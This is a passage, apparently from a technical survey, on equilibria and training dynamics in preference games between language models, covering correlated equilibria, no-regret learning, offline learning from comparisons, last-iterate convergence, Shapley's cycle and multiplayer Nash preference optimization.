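so the regularized equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the original game with error τ log N. Solving regularized games with τ of order 1/log N is therefore as hard as finding approximate equilibria with a constant error. A penalty above the uniqueness bound D/8 does avoid the problem, because it makes the game monotone, and monotone games are easy to solve.

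### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Suppose a mediator draws a list of responses y = (y₁, …, yₙ) from a joint distribution P and privately tells each player its own part. P is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying. For every player i, recommended response r and alternative t,

sum over y₋ᵢ of P(r, y₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(r, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(t, y₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

P is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by ignoring the mediator altogether. A player must decide this before seeing its recommendation, so the condition is only that, for every player i and response t,

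average of uᵢ(y) ≥ average of uᵢ(t, y₋ᵢ), with y drawn from P

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium whose recommendations are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The conditions that define correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are linear in P, so a linear program can find either kind in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

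In the joint-answer game, suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends "short" to both models on heads and "long" to both on tails. When one model is told to write short, its partner will also write short, so switching would cut the first model's payoff to 0.3. The same holds for "long", and each model's average payoff is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The mixed equilibrium also treats the two models alike, but it gives each an average payoff of only 0.5. A developer could implement the coin by putting the same random bit in both prompts.

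Some correlated equilibria require the recommendations to be private. Suppose two models each choose one of three responses, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. A win scores 1, and a loss or tie scores 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both models choose uniformly, and each scores 1/3 on average because they tie a third of the time. A mediator can instead choose uniformly among the six ordered pairs of different responses and privately tell each model its part of the pair. When one model is told to answer A, its opponent will answer B or C with equal probability. Answering A or B then wins half the time and answering C never wins, so the model can't gain by deviating. Because there are no ties, each model scores 1/2 on average. If the models could see both recommendations, the one due to lose would do better by switching.

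In two-player zero-sum games, correlation has no such benefit. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves that every correlated equilibrium of such a game has a payoff equal to the game's value.

Coarse correlated equilibria can be rather weak. In the same cycle, let identical answers count as half a win, which makes the game constant-sum, and let the mediator recommend the same response to both models, chosen uniformly. Each model wins half the time, and any fixed response would also win half the time, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a model told to answer A knows that its opponent will answer A as well, and could win every time by answering C. (The two conditions are equivalent if every player has only two responses, as in the joint-answer game.)

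Even coarse correlated equilibria can be hard to find in games with several steps. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding them is PPAD-hard in some of these games, even when a single player controls the moves between states. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that finding a correlated equilibrium in a game tree is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. These results could matter for training on long conversations, but the preference games considered here have a single step.

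### Hart and Schmeidler's proof

Since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, Nash's theorem implies that correlated equilibria exist. Hart and Schmeidler proved their existence using only the minimax theorem, and their proof applies to any finite game, whether or not the payoffs sum to zero. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (2010) sets out the structure of the argument.

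The proof constructs an auxiliary zero-sum game between the mediator and a challenger. The mediator picks a list of responses y. The challenger picks a player i and two of its responses, r and t, and so challenges the player to switch from r to t. If the mediator's list assigns r to player i, the challenger pays the mediator

uᵢ(r, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(t, y₋ᵢ)

which is what player i would lose by switching. Otherwise the payment is zero. A distribution P is a correlated equilibrium exactly when it gives the mediator an average payment of at least zero against every challenge. By the minimax theorem, such a P exists if the mediator can always secure at least zero when it moves second, knowing the probabilities with which the challenger randomizes.

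Let c(r, t) be the probability that the challenger picks player i and the switch from r to t. For each player, the mediator looks for a policy πᵢ that satisfies

πᵢ(r) · [sum over t of c(r, t)] = sum over t of πᵢ(t) · c(t, r) for every response r

If we treat c(r, t) as the rate at which player i switches from r to t, each response loses as much probability as it gains. Switching therefore leaves the player's policy unchanged, and with it the average payoff. If the mediator draws each player's response independently from such a policy, its average payment is zero.

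A second zero-sum game shows that a balanced policy exists. One side picks a response s, the other picks a response r, and the first side's average payoff is the outflow from r minus the inflow to r. If the second side uses probabilities q, the first can pick the response s with the largest q(s) and earn

sum over t of c(s, t) · [q(s) − q(t)] ≥ 0

By the minimax theorem, some policy πᵢ therefore guarantees at least zero for every r the other side picks, so no response has more inflow than outflow. Total inflow equals total outflow, so each response's inflow must equal its outflow.

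The mediator can reply to each challenge with independent policies for the players, but those policies depend on the challenger's probabilities. By the minimax theorem, these replies can be combined into one distribution that works against every challenge. The players' responses may be correlated in that distribution, so this argument does not prove Nash's theorem, which requires independent policies.

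### No-regret learning and deployment

No-regret learning reaches coarse correlated equilibria in every finite game. Suppose the players use policies π₁ᵗ, …, πₙᵗ in round t, for T rounds. Let P be the joint distribution of responses when we pick a round at random and draw each response from that round's policies. Player i's expected payoff under P is its average payoff over the rounds. If player i always answered z while the others followed P, its expected payoff would be the average payoff of z over the same rounds. Player i's regret per round is the most it could gain by switching to a fixed response, so if every player's regret per round goes to zero, P approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To reach a correlated equilibrium, players need the stronger guarantee that they could not have gained by replacing every use of one response with another.

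The argument does not determine which equilibrium the players approach, and it may be impossible to deploy the result as separate policies. In the joint-answer game, no-regret play that alternates between both players choosing short and both choosing long has the same joint distribution as the coin toss. But if the developer trains two new models to imitate the players' separate average policies, the models lose this coordination and earn 0.525 each instead of 0.75.

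To keep the higher payoff, the developer could store the models from every round, then pick one round at random and use both models from it. This works when the same developer runs both models. If the developer deploys only one, such as a defender trained against an attacker, there is no second model to share the random choice with. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because averaging each model separately over the rounds gives an approximate Nash equilibrium.

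### Learning from fixed data

So far the payoffs have been known, but a developer often has only a fixed set of recorded answers and judgments. The main risk is that training moves toward responses whose payoffs are estimated to be high only because the data contain little information about them. Many methods guard against this by lowering the estimated payoffs of poorly covered responses. Chen and Zhang show that the KL penalty can serve the same purpose.

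In their setup, each of n records contains a prompt, one response from each of m players, and a noisy reward for each player. The method fits a reward function for each player by least squares, from a finite class that contains the true one. A solver, which they assume is available, then finds an exact regularized Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. With high probability, the regularized Nash gap in the true game is at most of order

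m · C · exp(m/τ) / (τn)

up to logarithmic factors. The constant C comes from the coverage assumption. Consider any joint policy in which one player does whatever it likes while the others follow their reference policies. No combination of prompt and responses may be more than C times as likely under this policy as in the data. Earlier work required coverage around the equilibrium, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Chen and Zhang's condition refers only to the reference policies, so the developer can check it.

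Both constants can be very large. With two players, exp(m/τ) is about 55 at τ = 0.5 and nearly 500 million at τ = 0.1. The assumption also covers a player who always gives the same response, so every response must have probability at least 1/C in the data. This means C is at least the number of possible responses, which makes the bound too large to be useful for language models without a further assumption about how similar responses are related. For the zero-sum case, *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) uses a more flexible measure of how far two candidate payoff functions can differ on new responses relative to their average difference on the data.

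Errors in the estimated payoffs affect both the value of a player's policy and the value of its best deviation. In an equilibrium of the estimated game, the policy is a best reply, so the two effects cancel to first order, leaving only squared errors of order 1/n. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than the more usual 1/√n.

Finding the equilibrium is the hard step, so Chen and Zhang also give a method that needs no such solver. Each player repeatedly updates its policy by mirror descent, and with their step sizes the update simplifies to

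πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ μᵢ(y) · exp(average estimated payoff of y in rounds 1 to t / τ)

This is the regularized best reply to everything the other players have done so far. The penalty makes each player's objective strongly concave, so regret per round falls roughly as 1/T, faster than the 1/√T typical of unregularized learning. The output mixes all T rounds, and its gap as a coarse correlated equilibrium is of order 1/√n + 1/T. The rate in n is slower because the players' responses are now correlated, and a deviating player breaks that correlation. The two errors are then averages over different distributions and no longer cancel. Because the output is a joint distribution, it also has the deployment problem described above.

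Chen and Zhang assume that the data contain rewards rather than comparisons. This assumption matters little if a player's payoff is its win rate against the other player's response, because a verdict of 1 or 0 is a noisy measurement of that win rate. It matters more when judges compare two whole outcomes, such as two joint answers, because the verdict then depends only on the difference between their rewards.

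### Learning from comparisons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study that case in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each record contains two complete plays of a game, and each player's own preference between them follows a Bradley-Terry model. Data that cover the best policy are enough for a single learner to find a good one, but they prove that with several players, data covering only a Nash equilibrium are not enough.

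The counterexample is in effect a preference game with two responses. In one version the first response always beats the second, and in the other the second always beats the first. If both players give the same response, each gets half a win. Suppose the data contain only plays of this kind. They include the equilibrium of each version, but both players always get 0.5, so the data are the same in both versions. If the players give the first response with probabilities p and q, the Nash gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in the first version and (p + q)/2 in the second. These gaps sum to 1, so any learner has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the versions.

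It is sufficient for the data to have *unilateral coverage*, which means that it covers an equilibrium and every outcome that one player could reach by deviating from it alone. The method behind this result computes upper and lower bounds on each player's rewards and picks the policies with the smallest cautious estimate of the Nash gap. It isn't computationally efficient, so the experiments use a simpler method with neural networks.

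In Overcooked, a cooking game for two cooperating agents, the average score was 3 with data from expert pairs only and 35 when a quarter of the data came from random play. It rose to 222 when another quarter came from an expert playing with a weaker partner, and to 239 with an even mix that also included pairs of weaker players. In a simpler navigation task, the mix made almost no difference. This is limited evidence about non-zero-sum preference games because the preferences were simulated, none of the agents were language models, and training maximized the sum of the agents' rewards. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) also learns a separate reward for each agent from comparisons, then adds the rewards together, which removes any conflict between the agents.

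Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, keep the players' rewards separate and let an attacker alter a fraction ε of the comparisons. If the data cover every direction in which rewards can vary, the attack adds an amount nearly proportional to ε to the Nash gap. Under unilateral coverage, it adds an amount proportional to √ε, so corrupting 1 percent of the data could add on the order of 0.1 to the gap instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The methods for both cases are computationally intractable. For coarse correlated equilibria, Nika and colleagues obtain the same √ε dependence in quasi-polynomial time by running a no-regret algorithm at each step of the game.

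## Whether training converges to an equilibrium

Training updates models in small steps, each based on how the models currently perform against one another. Several update rules provably bring the current policy to an equilibrium in zero-sum preference games, but the same kind of update can cycle forever when the payoffs don't sum to zero.

### Last-iterate methods for zero-sum games

Under multiplicative weights, a response gains probability according to its win rate against the current policy. The average of the policies converges, but the current policy tends to move away from equilibrium. Suppose some equilibrium π⋆ gives every response a positive probability. Every policy then wins exactly half of its comparisons with π⋆, and substituting the update into the KL divergence gives

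KL(π⋆, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π⋆, πₜ) = log [average of exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) over y drawn from πₜ] − η/2

The average win rate of πₜ against itself is 1/2, so by Jensen's inequality the right-hand side is never negative. It is positive unless πₜ is already an equilibrium. When three responses form a preference cycle, the policy spirals outward.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, remove the problem by measuring win rates against the new policy instead of the old one:

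πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)/τ)

The same calculation now gives

KL(π⋆, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π⋆, πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ)

so every move brings the policy closer to π⋆. The new policy appears on both sides of the update, which makes it the equilibrium of a KL-regularized game with πₜ as the reference. COMAL solves this game with an inner loop, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. With a suitable step size η, each inner step multiplies the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2. The current policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game even if the inner solutions are only approximate, provided that their errors shrink about as fast as 1/t⁴.

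Wang and colleagues follow the same plan in magnetic preference optimization, where they call the reference a magnet. The inner loop also converges exponentially, and moving the magnet leads to the original equilibrium, though they state no rate for this. Liu and colleagues write that this result requires exact solutions of every regularized game, but Wang and colleagues cite their own theorem for approximate solutions.

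A cheaper approach is to predict the payoffs against the next policy by extrapolating from the last two rounds:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y ≻ πₜ₋₁)])

Optimistic multiplicative weights needs no inner loop. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, after an irregular initial period, its KL divergence from equilibrium falls exponentially. Reaching a Nash gap of δ then takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/δ), compared with roughly 1/δ² for magnetic preference optimization.

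The convergence guarantees for COMAL and the optimistic method both assume an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. This assumption is doubtful for language models, although Liu and colleagues call it mild. A model with a softmax output gives some probability to gibberish, but a response that usually loses to the equilibrium policy can't be part of any equilibrium. The optimistic method's convergence rate also depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, which is at most one divided by the number of responses. Chen and colleagues found that the method did better than the alternatives on games with 10 and 100 responses, but they lacked the resources to train a language model with it.

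Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 rounds, updating the reference every six rounds. Their judge averaged the preference probabilities of two reward models. The final COMAL model won between 60 and 64 percent of comparisons with the best checkpoints from the two strongest rival methods. It won 90 percent against the starting model, while one of those rivals won 94 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B, COMAL's win rates against the same two methods were 57 and 58 percent. The same judge was used for training and evaluation, so these figures measure progress in the training game rather than agreement with people.

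### A cycle in which ties pay nobody

In the earlier cycle, where A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A and only a win scores a point, the only Nash equilibrium is uniform play. With two separate models, this is a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, with one player's responses relabeled. Shapley used it to show that *fictitious play*, in which each player gives the best reply to the record of its opponent's past responses, need not converge. Julia Robinson had proved in 1951 that the frequencies of the responses under fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

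Let model 1 start with A and model 2 with B, and let a model keep its current answer when two replies look equally good. The first 74 rounds go as follows:

| Rounds | Model 1 | Model 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Model 1 |
| 2–3 | A | C | Model 2 |
| 4–7 | B | C | Model 1 |
| 8–14 | B | A | Model 2 |
| 15–26 | C | A | Model 1 |
| 27–45 | C | B | Model 2 |
| 46–74 | A | B | Model 1 |

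After round 3, for example, model 2 has answered C twice and B once. B would have beaten C twice, while A would have beaten B only once, so model 1 switches to B. Model 2 now loses every round, but its record of model 1 still contains three As and no Bs. It keeps answering C until the Bs outnumber the As, which takes four rounds.

The runs have lengths 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29, and each later run is about 47 percent longer than the one before. Because the runs grow in proportion to the number of rounds already played, the frequencies never converge. Each response's share of a model's answers eventually swings between about 13 and 59 percent instead of approaching one third. The Nash gap of the average policies is 0.34 after 74 rounds and approaches 0.28 at later switches.

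The models never tie, so their scores add to 1 in every round, which is more than the total of 2/3 at the Nash equilibrium. They also have little regret. Model 1, for example, won 46 of the 74 rounds, and its best fixed answer would have won 49. Play is therefore close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the models' separate average policies are far from a Nash equilibrium.

A single model that plays itself behaves differently under the same scoring rule. It has only one record, and if it starts with A, its answers are A, C, C, B, B, B, A, A, A, C, C, C and so on. The runs stay at three rounds, so the frequencies approach one third each and the average policy converges to an equilibrium. However, both copies always give the same answer, so every round is a tie and neither ever scores, which is the worst possible result for the current policy.

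If each player scores 1/2 for a tie, the game is constant-sum and Robinson's theorem applies. From the same start, two separate models produce runs of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 rounds. These runs also get longer, but each is a shrinking share of the history, so the frequencies slowly converge.

Multiplicative weights shows a similar contrast. Very close to the uniform equilibrium, we can replace the update by a linear one and compute how much a small departure changes per step. With η = 0.1, the changes are:

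| | Ties pay nobody | Ties pay 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | Grows by 1.7% | Grows by 0.04% |
| One model playing itself | Shrinks by 1.6% | Grows by 0.04% |

When neither model is rewarded for a tie, any departure from equilibrium that two separate models share shrinks during training, but a difference between them grows. If one model leans toward A, the other gains by leaning away from A, because identical answers earn nothing. A single model can't differ from itself, so it has only the kind of departure that shrinks, and even its current policy converges. Whether this scoring rule prevents convergence therefore depends on whether the developer trains one model or two.

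### What no update rule can guarantee

Shapley's example leaves open whether another rule would converge in every game. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) rules this out for a large class of rules. A rule is *uncoupled* if each player's updates can depend on what the other players do but not on their payoff functions. No uncoupled rule that adjusts policies smoothly and deterministically based on the current policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a unique equilibrium.

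The result applies to the usual way of training two models with separate judges, where each model learns only from its own judge. It does not apply when the game is known to be zero-sum, because each player can then work out its opponent's payoffs from its own. A developer who trains both models could also avoid the restriction by using both judges together.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), show that uncoupled search can also succeed if players experiment at random and remember some past play. If a game has an equilibrium without randomized policies, remembering two rounds is enough. Each player can repeat its action if everyone played the same way in both rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. This amounts to a blind search, so it is no use when the actions are all the texts a language model could write.

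*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the uncoupled condition and lets the rule depend on everybody's payoffs, but still requires it to be continuous, deterministic and without memory. A pair of policies is *chain recurrent* if the players can return to it by following the rule with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. This covers fixed points, cycles and more complicated forms of repetition. The paper proves that in some games, no such rule makes the chain recurrent pairs exactly the Nash equilibria.

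The example is a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If play always settled on the loop, the rule would in effect continuously shrink the space of all policy pairs onto it. That is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't. One can't shrink a disc onto its rim in the same way.

The theorem excludes only rules that always converge to an equilibrium and also let players stay at every equilibrium they reach. A rule that moves the players straight to one chosen equilibrium, even when they start at another, always converges and doesn't contradict the theorem. But letting players stay is a natural requirement when they learn from their own payoffs, since no player has a reason to move at an equilibrium.

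The example is also a special case because it has infinitely many equilibria. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works by moving straight toward one known equilibrium at a speed proportional to the Nash gap. But finding that equilibrium is the PPAD-complete problem that training was supposed to solve. They also show that for some games, including every slightly changed version of their example, no rule makes the chain recurrent pairs exactly the set of approximate equilibria. Their proof covers errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In those games, a rule can still always end at an approximate equilibrium.

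### Convergence in monotone games

None of these results prevents convergence in particular classes of games. For monotone games, the regularized update used in magnetic preference optimization converges exponentially, with any number of players. Let uᵢ,ₜ(y) be player i's expected payoff from response y against the other players' current policies. Each player moves to the policy that maximizes

average of uᵢ,ₜ(y) − τ · KL(πᵢ, μᵢ) − (1/η) · KL(πᵢ, πᵢ,ₜ)

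The first penalty ties the player to its reference and the second to its current policy. The solution is

πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [πᵢ,ₜ(y) · μᵢ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · uᵢ,ₜ(y))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

Let π⋆ be the regularized equilibrium, uᵢ⋆ the payoffs there, and Kₜ the sum over players of KL(πᵢ⋆, πᵢ,ₜ). We want to show that Kₜ shrinks by a fixed factor every round.

1. Take logarithms of the update and of the equilibrium condition πᵢ⋆(y) ∝ μᵢ(y) · exp(uᵢ⋆(y)/τ). Combining them gives the exact identity

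   Kₜ − Kₜ₊₁ = M + ητ(Kₜ₊₁ + R) − η · G

Here M is the sum of KL(πᵢ,ₜ₊₁, πᵢ,ₜ), R is the sum of KL(πᵢ,ₜ₊₁, πᵢ⋆), and G is the sum of (uᵢ,ₜ − uᵢ⋆) · (πᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − πᵢ⋆). If G contained the payoffs of round t + 1 instead of round t, monotonicity would make it zero or negative, which could only help. The error from using the old payoffs is small if the policies moved little. Suppose the payoffs change at most L times as much as the policies do. Then, by Pinsker's inequality, this error adds at most M + η²L²R to η · G. If η ≤ τ/L², this is at most M + ητR, which the identity already supplies.

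What remains is

(1 + ητ) · Kₜ₊₁ ≤ Kₜ

For two players with payoffs between 0 and 1, L is 1/2, so η can be as large as 4τ. With τ = 0.1, reducing Kₜ tenfold then takes at most 59 rounds. With τ = 0.01, the bound is about 5,800 rounds, because it grows as 1/τ².

The derivation also works for some games that aren't monotone without the penalty. With two players, the payoffs violate monotonicity by at most an amount proportional to D, the measure of distance from zero-sum used in the uniqueness bound. If τ exceeds D/8, the penalty offsets the violation, and the derivation holds with τ − D/8 in place of τ in both the step size and the rate. So a penalty slightly stronger than the one that guarantees a unique equilibrium also guarantees that training finds it.

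In the cycle where neither model scores on a tie, D = 2, so any τ above 0.25 is enough. In the linear approximation, with a uniform reference and small steps, the difference between two separate models shrinks near the equilibrium if τ is above 1/6. It grows if τ is below 1/6, so a penalty that weak doesn't stop the models from cycling.

### Potential and near-potential games

Training can also converge when there are several equilibria and the game isn't monotone, if all players are in effect climbing the same hill. The joint-answer game is an example. It has an exact potential:

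| | Model 2 short | Model 2 long |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 short | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model 1 long | 0 | 0.6 |

If model 1 leaves "both short", for instance, its payoff and the potential both fall by 0.6. Any sequence in which one model at a time improves its payoff must therefore end. It may end at either pure equilibrium, since the potential has equally high peaks at both.

Few games have an exact potential. An *α-potential game* has a function Φ such that whenever one player changes its policy alone, the change in its payoff and the change in Φ differ by at most α. At a maximum of Φ, no player can gain more than α by deviating. One example is a game in which two judges almost agree about a joint answer. If each judge's probability is always within 0.01 of some common score, that score serves as Φ, and α is at most 0.02.

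Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, apply the regularized update of the previous subsection to these games. They estimate payoffs from n recorded plays, run T rounds and keep the policies of one round drawn at random. For m players, their theorem bounds the expected regularized Nash gap by the sum of three terms, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

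- m√m/√T, for stopping after T rounds
- mα, for the mismatch between payoffs and potential
- m · C · exp((m − 1)/τ)/(τn), for estimating payoffs from data

The assumptions about the data and the candidate reward functions, including the coverage constant C, are the same as in Chen and Zhang's result for general games. The steps must also be small, of order 1/m. The output comes from a single round, so it consists of separate policies that can be deployed without a shared random signal, unlike the coarse correlated equilibrium that Chen and Zhang's tractable method finds in general games.

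Each player's update raises the potential, apart from errors of order α, and the potential is bounded, so the policies can't keep moving by large amounts. Each update also moves the player's policy a fixed fraction of the way, in log-probabilities, toward the regularized best reply. A player that has almost stopped moving must therefore be close to its best reply.

The second part is weak for language models. The proof compares the two distances by dividing by the smallest probability that a reference policy gives to any response. This probability is tiny for a language model, so the constant in front of 1/√T is enormous. The same factor should also multiply the α term, so the printed proof does not establish the stated floor of mα. The result is better supported for exact potential games with few responses.

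Every finite game is an α-potential game for some α, but this fact is of limited use. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a constant Φ achieves α = 1, and no Φ achieves a smaller α for Shapley's cycle. The cycle passes through the six pairs of answers in the table of rounds, and each switch raises the switching model's payoff from 0 to 1. Over one full cycle the gains add up to 6 while Φ returns to its starting value, so for at least one switch the gain and the change in Φ differ by at least 1.

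### Training at model scale

The proofs above treat a policy as a table of probabilities that the developer can set exactly. In practice, the payoffs come from samples. If every payoff estimate is off by at most e, the derivation for monotone games still works, but Kₜ is only guaranteed to fall to about

2m · e²/τ²

For two players with e = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 0.04. With τ = 0.01 it is 4, which is too large to be useful. Estimating one response's win rate with a standard error of 0.01 takes up to 2,500 comparisons, so estimating every response's win rate accurately is infeasible. The limit is a worst-case bound and does not account for random errors, which can partly cancel over many rounds.

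Networks add a second kind of error, because the same weights determine the answers to all prompts. Training on one prompt changes the probabilities for others, and there may be no setting of the weights that matches the intended update exactly. An error of ξ in the fitted log-probabilities has about the same effect as a payoff error of ξ/η. A smaller step size η therefore makes an accurate fit more important, although it reduces the error from using old payoffs.

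Training can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium if one network plays two roles, such as attacker and defender, and the developer adds the gradients of the two objectives. The sum is zero wherever the two gradients cancel, but an equilibrium would require each gradient to be zero.

Inner loops take a lot of computation and are rarely run to the end. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the three methods that needed inner loops failed to converge with ten inner steps per update, even after an extensive search over settings. They already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the methods without inner loops. The COMAL results suggest that rough solutions can still improve a language model, since each new reference came after only six rounds of training. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how close the model was to equilibrium.

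### Estimating the Nash gap

A developer can't check every possible deviation, but can train a model to look for a good one. The procedure for each player i is:

1. Freeze all the models, and make a copy of player i's model to serve as the challenger.
2. Train the challenger against the other frozen models, using player i's own judge and penalty.
3. On new prompts, compare the challenger's payoff with that of the original model against the same opponents.

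The sum of the differences estimates the Nash gap. If a challenger does worse than the original, that player's difference counts as zero, since the player can always choose not to deviate. In a zero-sum preference game where a model plays itself, one challenger is enough, and the unpenalized gap is at least twice the amount by which the challenger's win rate exceeds one half. In other games, each player needs its own challenger, and the developer must also measure the original payoffs because they need not equal one half.

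Apart from sampling error, this estimate can only be too low, because the challenger may miss the best deviation. A large estimate therefore shows that the models are not at an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the challenger was poorly trained. The developer can make a small estimate more convincing by training several challengers for longer and from different starting points, then testing the best one on prompts not used to choose it. With 1,000 independent comparisons, a win rate near one half has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or 6 points for the gap in self-play.

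The win rates in the COMAL experiment are a weaker check of this kind. None of the rival models beat the COMAL model, but nobody had trained them to beat it.

With a KL penalty, there is an alternative that needs no challenger. The earlier formula for the regularized best reply bᵢ implies that player i could gain exactly τ · KL(πᵢ, bᵢ) by deviating, which Zhang and colleagues prove for zero-sum games. The gain also equals

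τ · log [average of exp(uᵢ(y)/τ) over y drawn from μᵢ] − player i's current penalized payoff

so the developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring each one against the current opponents. This works best when τ is large. The exponentials can differ by a factor of exp(1/τ), so when τ is small, a few rare responses may account for almost the entire average. A sample that misses them makes the gap look too small, and a trained challenger is then more likely to find them.

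## Games among more than two models

When three or more models compete, a developer has to decide how to score one response against several others. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer response A and 40 percent prefer response B. Two models give A and a third gives B.

One option is to compare the responses in pairs and average the results. The third model then wins 0.4, and it would win 0.5 by switching to A. The other option, a one-against-many comparison, is to show each user all three responses and let the user pick one, choosing at random between identical favorites. The third model again wins 0.4, but the other two split the users who prefer A and win 0.3 each. If the third model switched to A, its share would fall to 1/3. If one of the others switched to B, its share would fall to 0.2. Averaged pairwise comparisons therefore reward every model for giving the response the majority prefers,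 while one-against-many comparisons reward a model for giving a response preferred by users whom the other models don't satisfy.

The *Plackett-Luce model* is the standard formula for one-against-many comparisons. It gives each response a reward, and the probability that y₁ wins against y₂, …, yₙ is

P(y₁ ≻ {y₂, …, yₙ} | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + … + exp r(x, yₙ)]

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. If y₁ beats each of two equally good rivals 60 percent of the time in pairwise comparisons, it is chosen over both in a three-way comparison 43 percent of the time. Like Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce assumes that everybody shares the same rewards. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models, in which each group of users has its own rewards, can represent a divided population.

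### Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization

Wu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Self-Play Preference Optimization, use elements of both designs in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO). In their game, n policies share one judge, and player i maximizes

average of P(yᵢ ≻ {yⱼ : j ≠ i} | x) − τ · KL(πᵢ, μ), with each yⱼ drawn from πⱼ

This objective is one-against-many. The update that is supposed to solve the game, however, uses averaged pairwise win rates and omits the penalty:

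πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [product over j ≠ i of πⱼ,ₜ(y)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp(η · average over j ≠ i of P(y ≻ πⱼ,ₜ))

Each player starts from the geometric mean of its opponents' policies and raises the probability of responses that beat those opponents more often.

Nobody can compute the normalizing constant, which is a sum over all possible responses, so the loss works with pairs. For two responses y and z, let

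h(y, z) = log [π(y)/π(z)] − average over j ≠ i of log [πⱼ,ₜ(y)/πⱼ,ₜ(z)]

The update holds exactly when h(y, z) equals η times the difference between the average win rates of y and z. Measuring those win rates would take many comparisons. The practical loss needs only one verdict on two responses from the current model:

average of [h(winner, loser) − c]²

If the current model's only opponent is itself, this loss has the same minimum as the exact one when c = η/2. Wu and colleagues give 1/(2η) instead, which fits an earlier method that divides the win rates by η. With other opponents, the minima generally differ because the verdicts still measure win rates against the current model, not against those opponents.

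This matters for the version that Wu and colleagues test most, in which the opponents are past checkpoints of the same model. The loss replaces the average in h with a weighted sum over checkpoints. In each round the current model writes pairs of responses and the judge compares them. The checkpoints write nothing. With a constant c, the exact solution is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^λ₀ · πₜ₋₁(y)^λ₁ · … · exp(2c · P(y ≻ πₜ))

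The past checkpoints therefore act as extra reference models that restrain the policy, and its only opponent is its current self. INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization) ties the policy to both its current version and the initial model. It solves a two-player zero-sum game, and its update has the same form as the regularized update of the previous section, but Wu and colleagues count players differently and call it a three-player method. They themselves compare a variant that uses outside language models as opponents to distillation, in which a model learns to imitate several teachers.

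### Does average play reach an equilibrium?

Wu and colleagues state that the average policy under their update approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. This is plausible when payoffs are averaged pairwise win rates, because subtracting one half from each win rate gives a zero-sum polymatrix game, in which the averages of no-regret play approach equilibrium. Equivalently, Cai and colleagues state that in these games the players' marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

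The usual regret bound doesn't cover the update directly, because each player starts from its opponents' policies instead of its own. For small η, taking logarithms of the update and subtracting the average over all players shows that each player's deviation from the average log-probabilities is multiplied by about −1/(n − 1) in every round, so with three players its size halves. With three or more players, the policies are therefore almost the same after a few rounds, and starting from opponents' policies makes little difference. From then on the update is that of Self-Play Preference Optimization, which has a 1/√T guarantee, and the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the two-player game.

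The claim does not follow for the one-against-many objective. Without penalties, the payoffs still add to one because exactly one response wins, but a player's payoff is no longer a sum over pairs, and with three players a constant sum alone does not imply the claim. The works that Wu and colleagues cite don't supply the missing proof. Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* proves a regret bound for a single player. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* proves convergence to correlated equilibria. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) notes that research on non-zero-sum games typically aims for weaker equilibria such as these.

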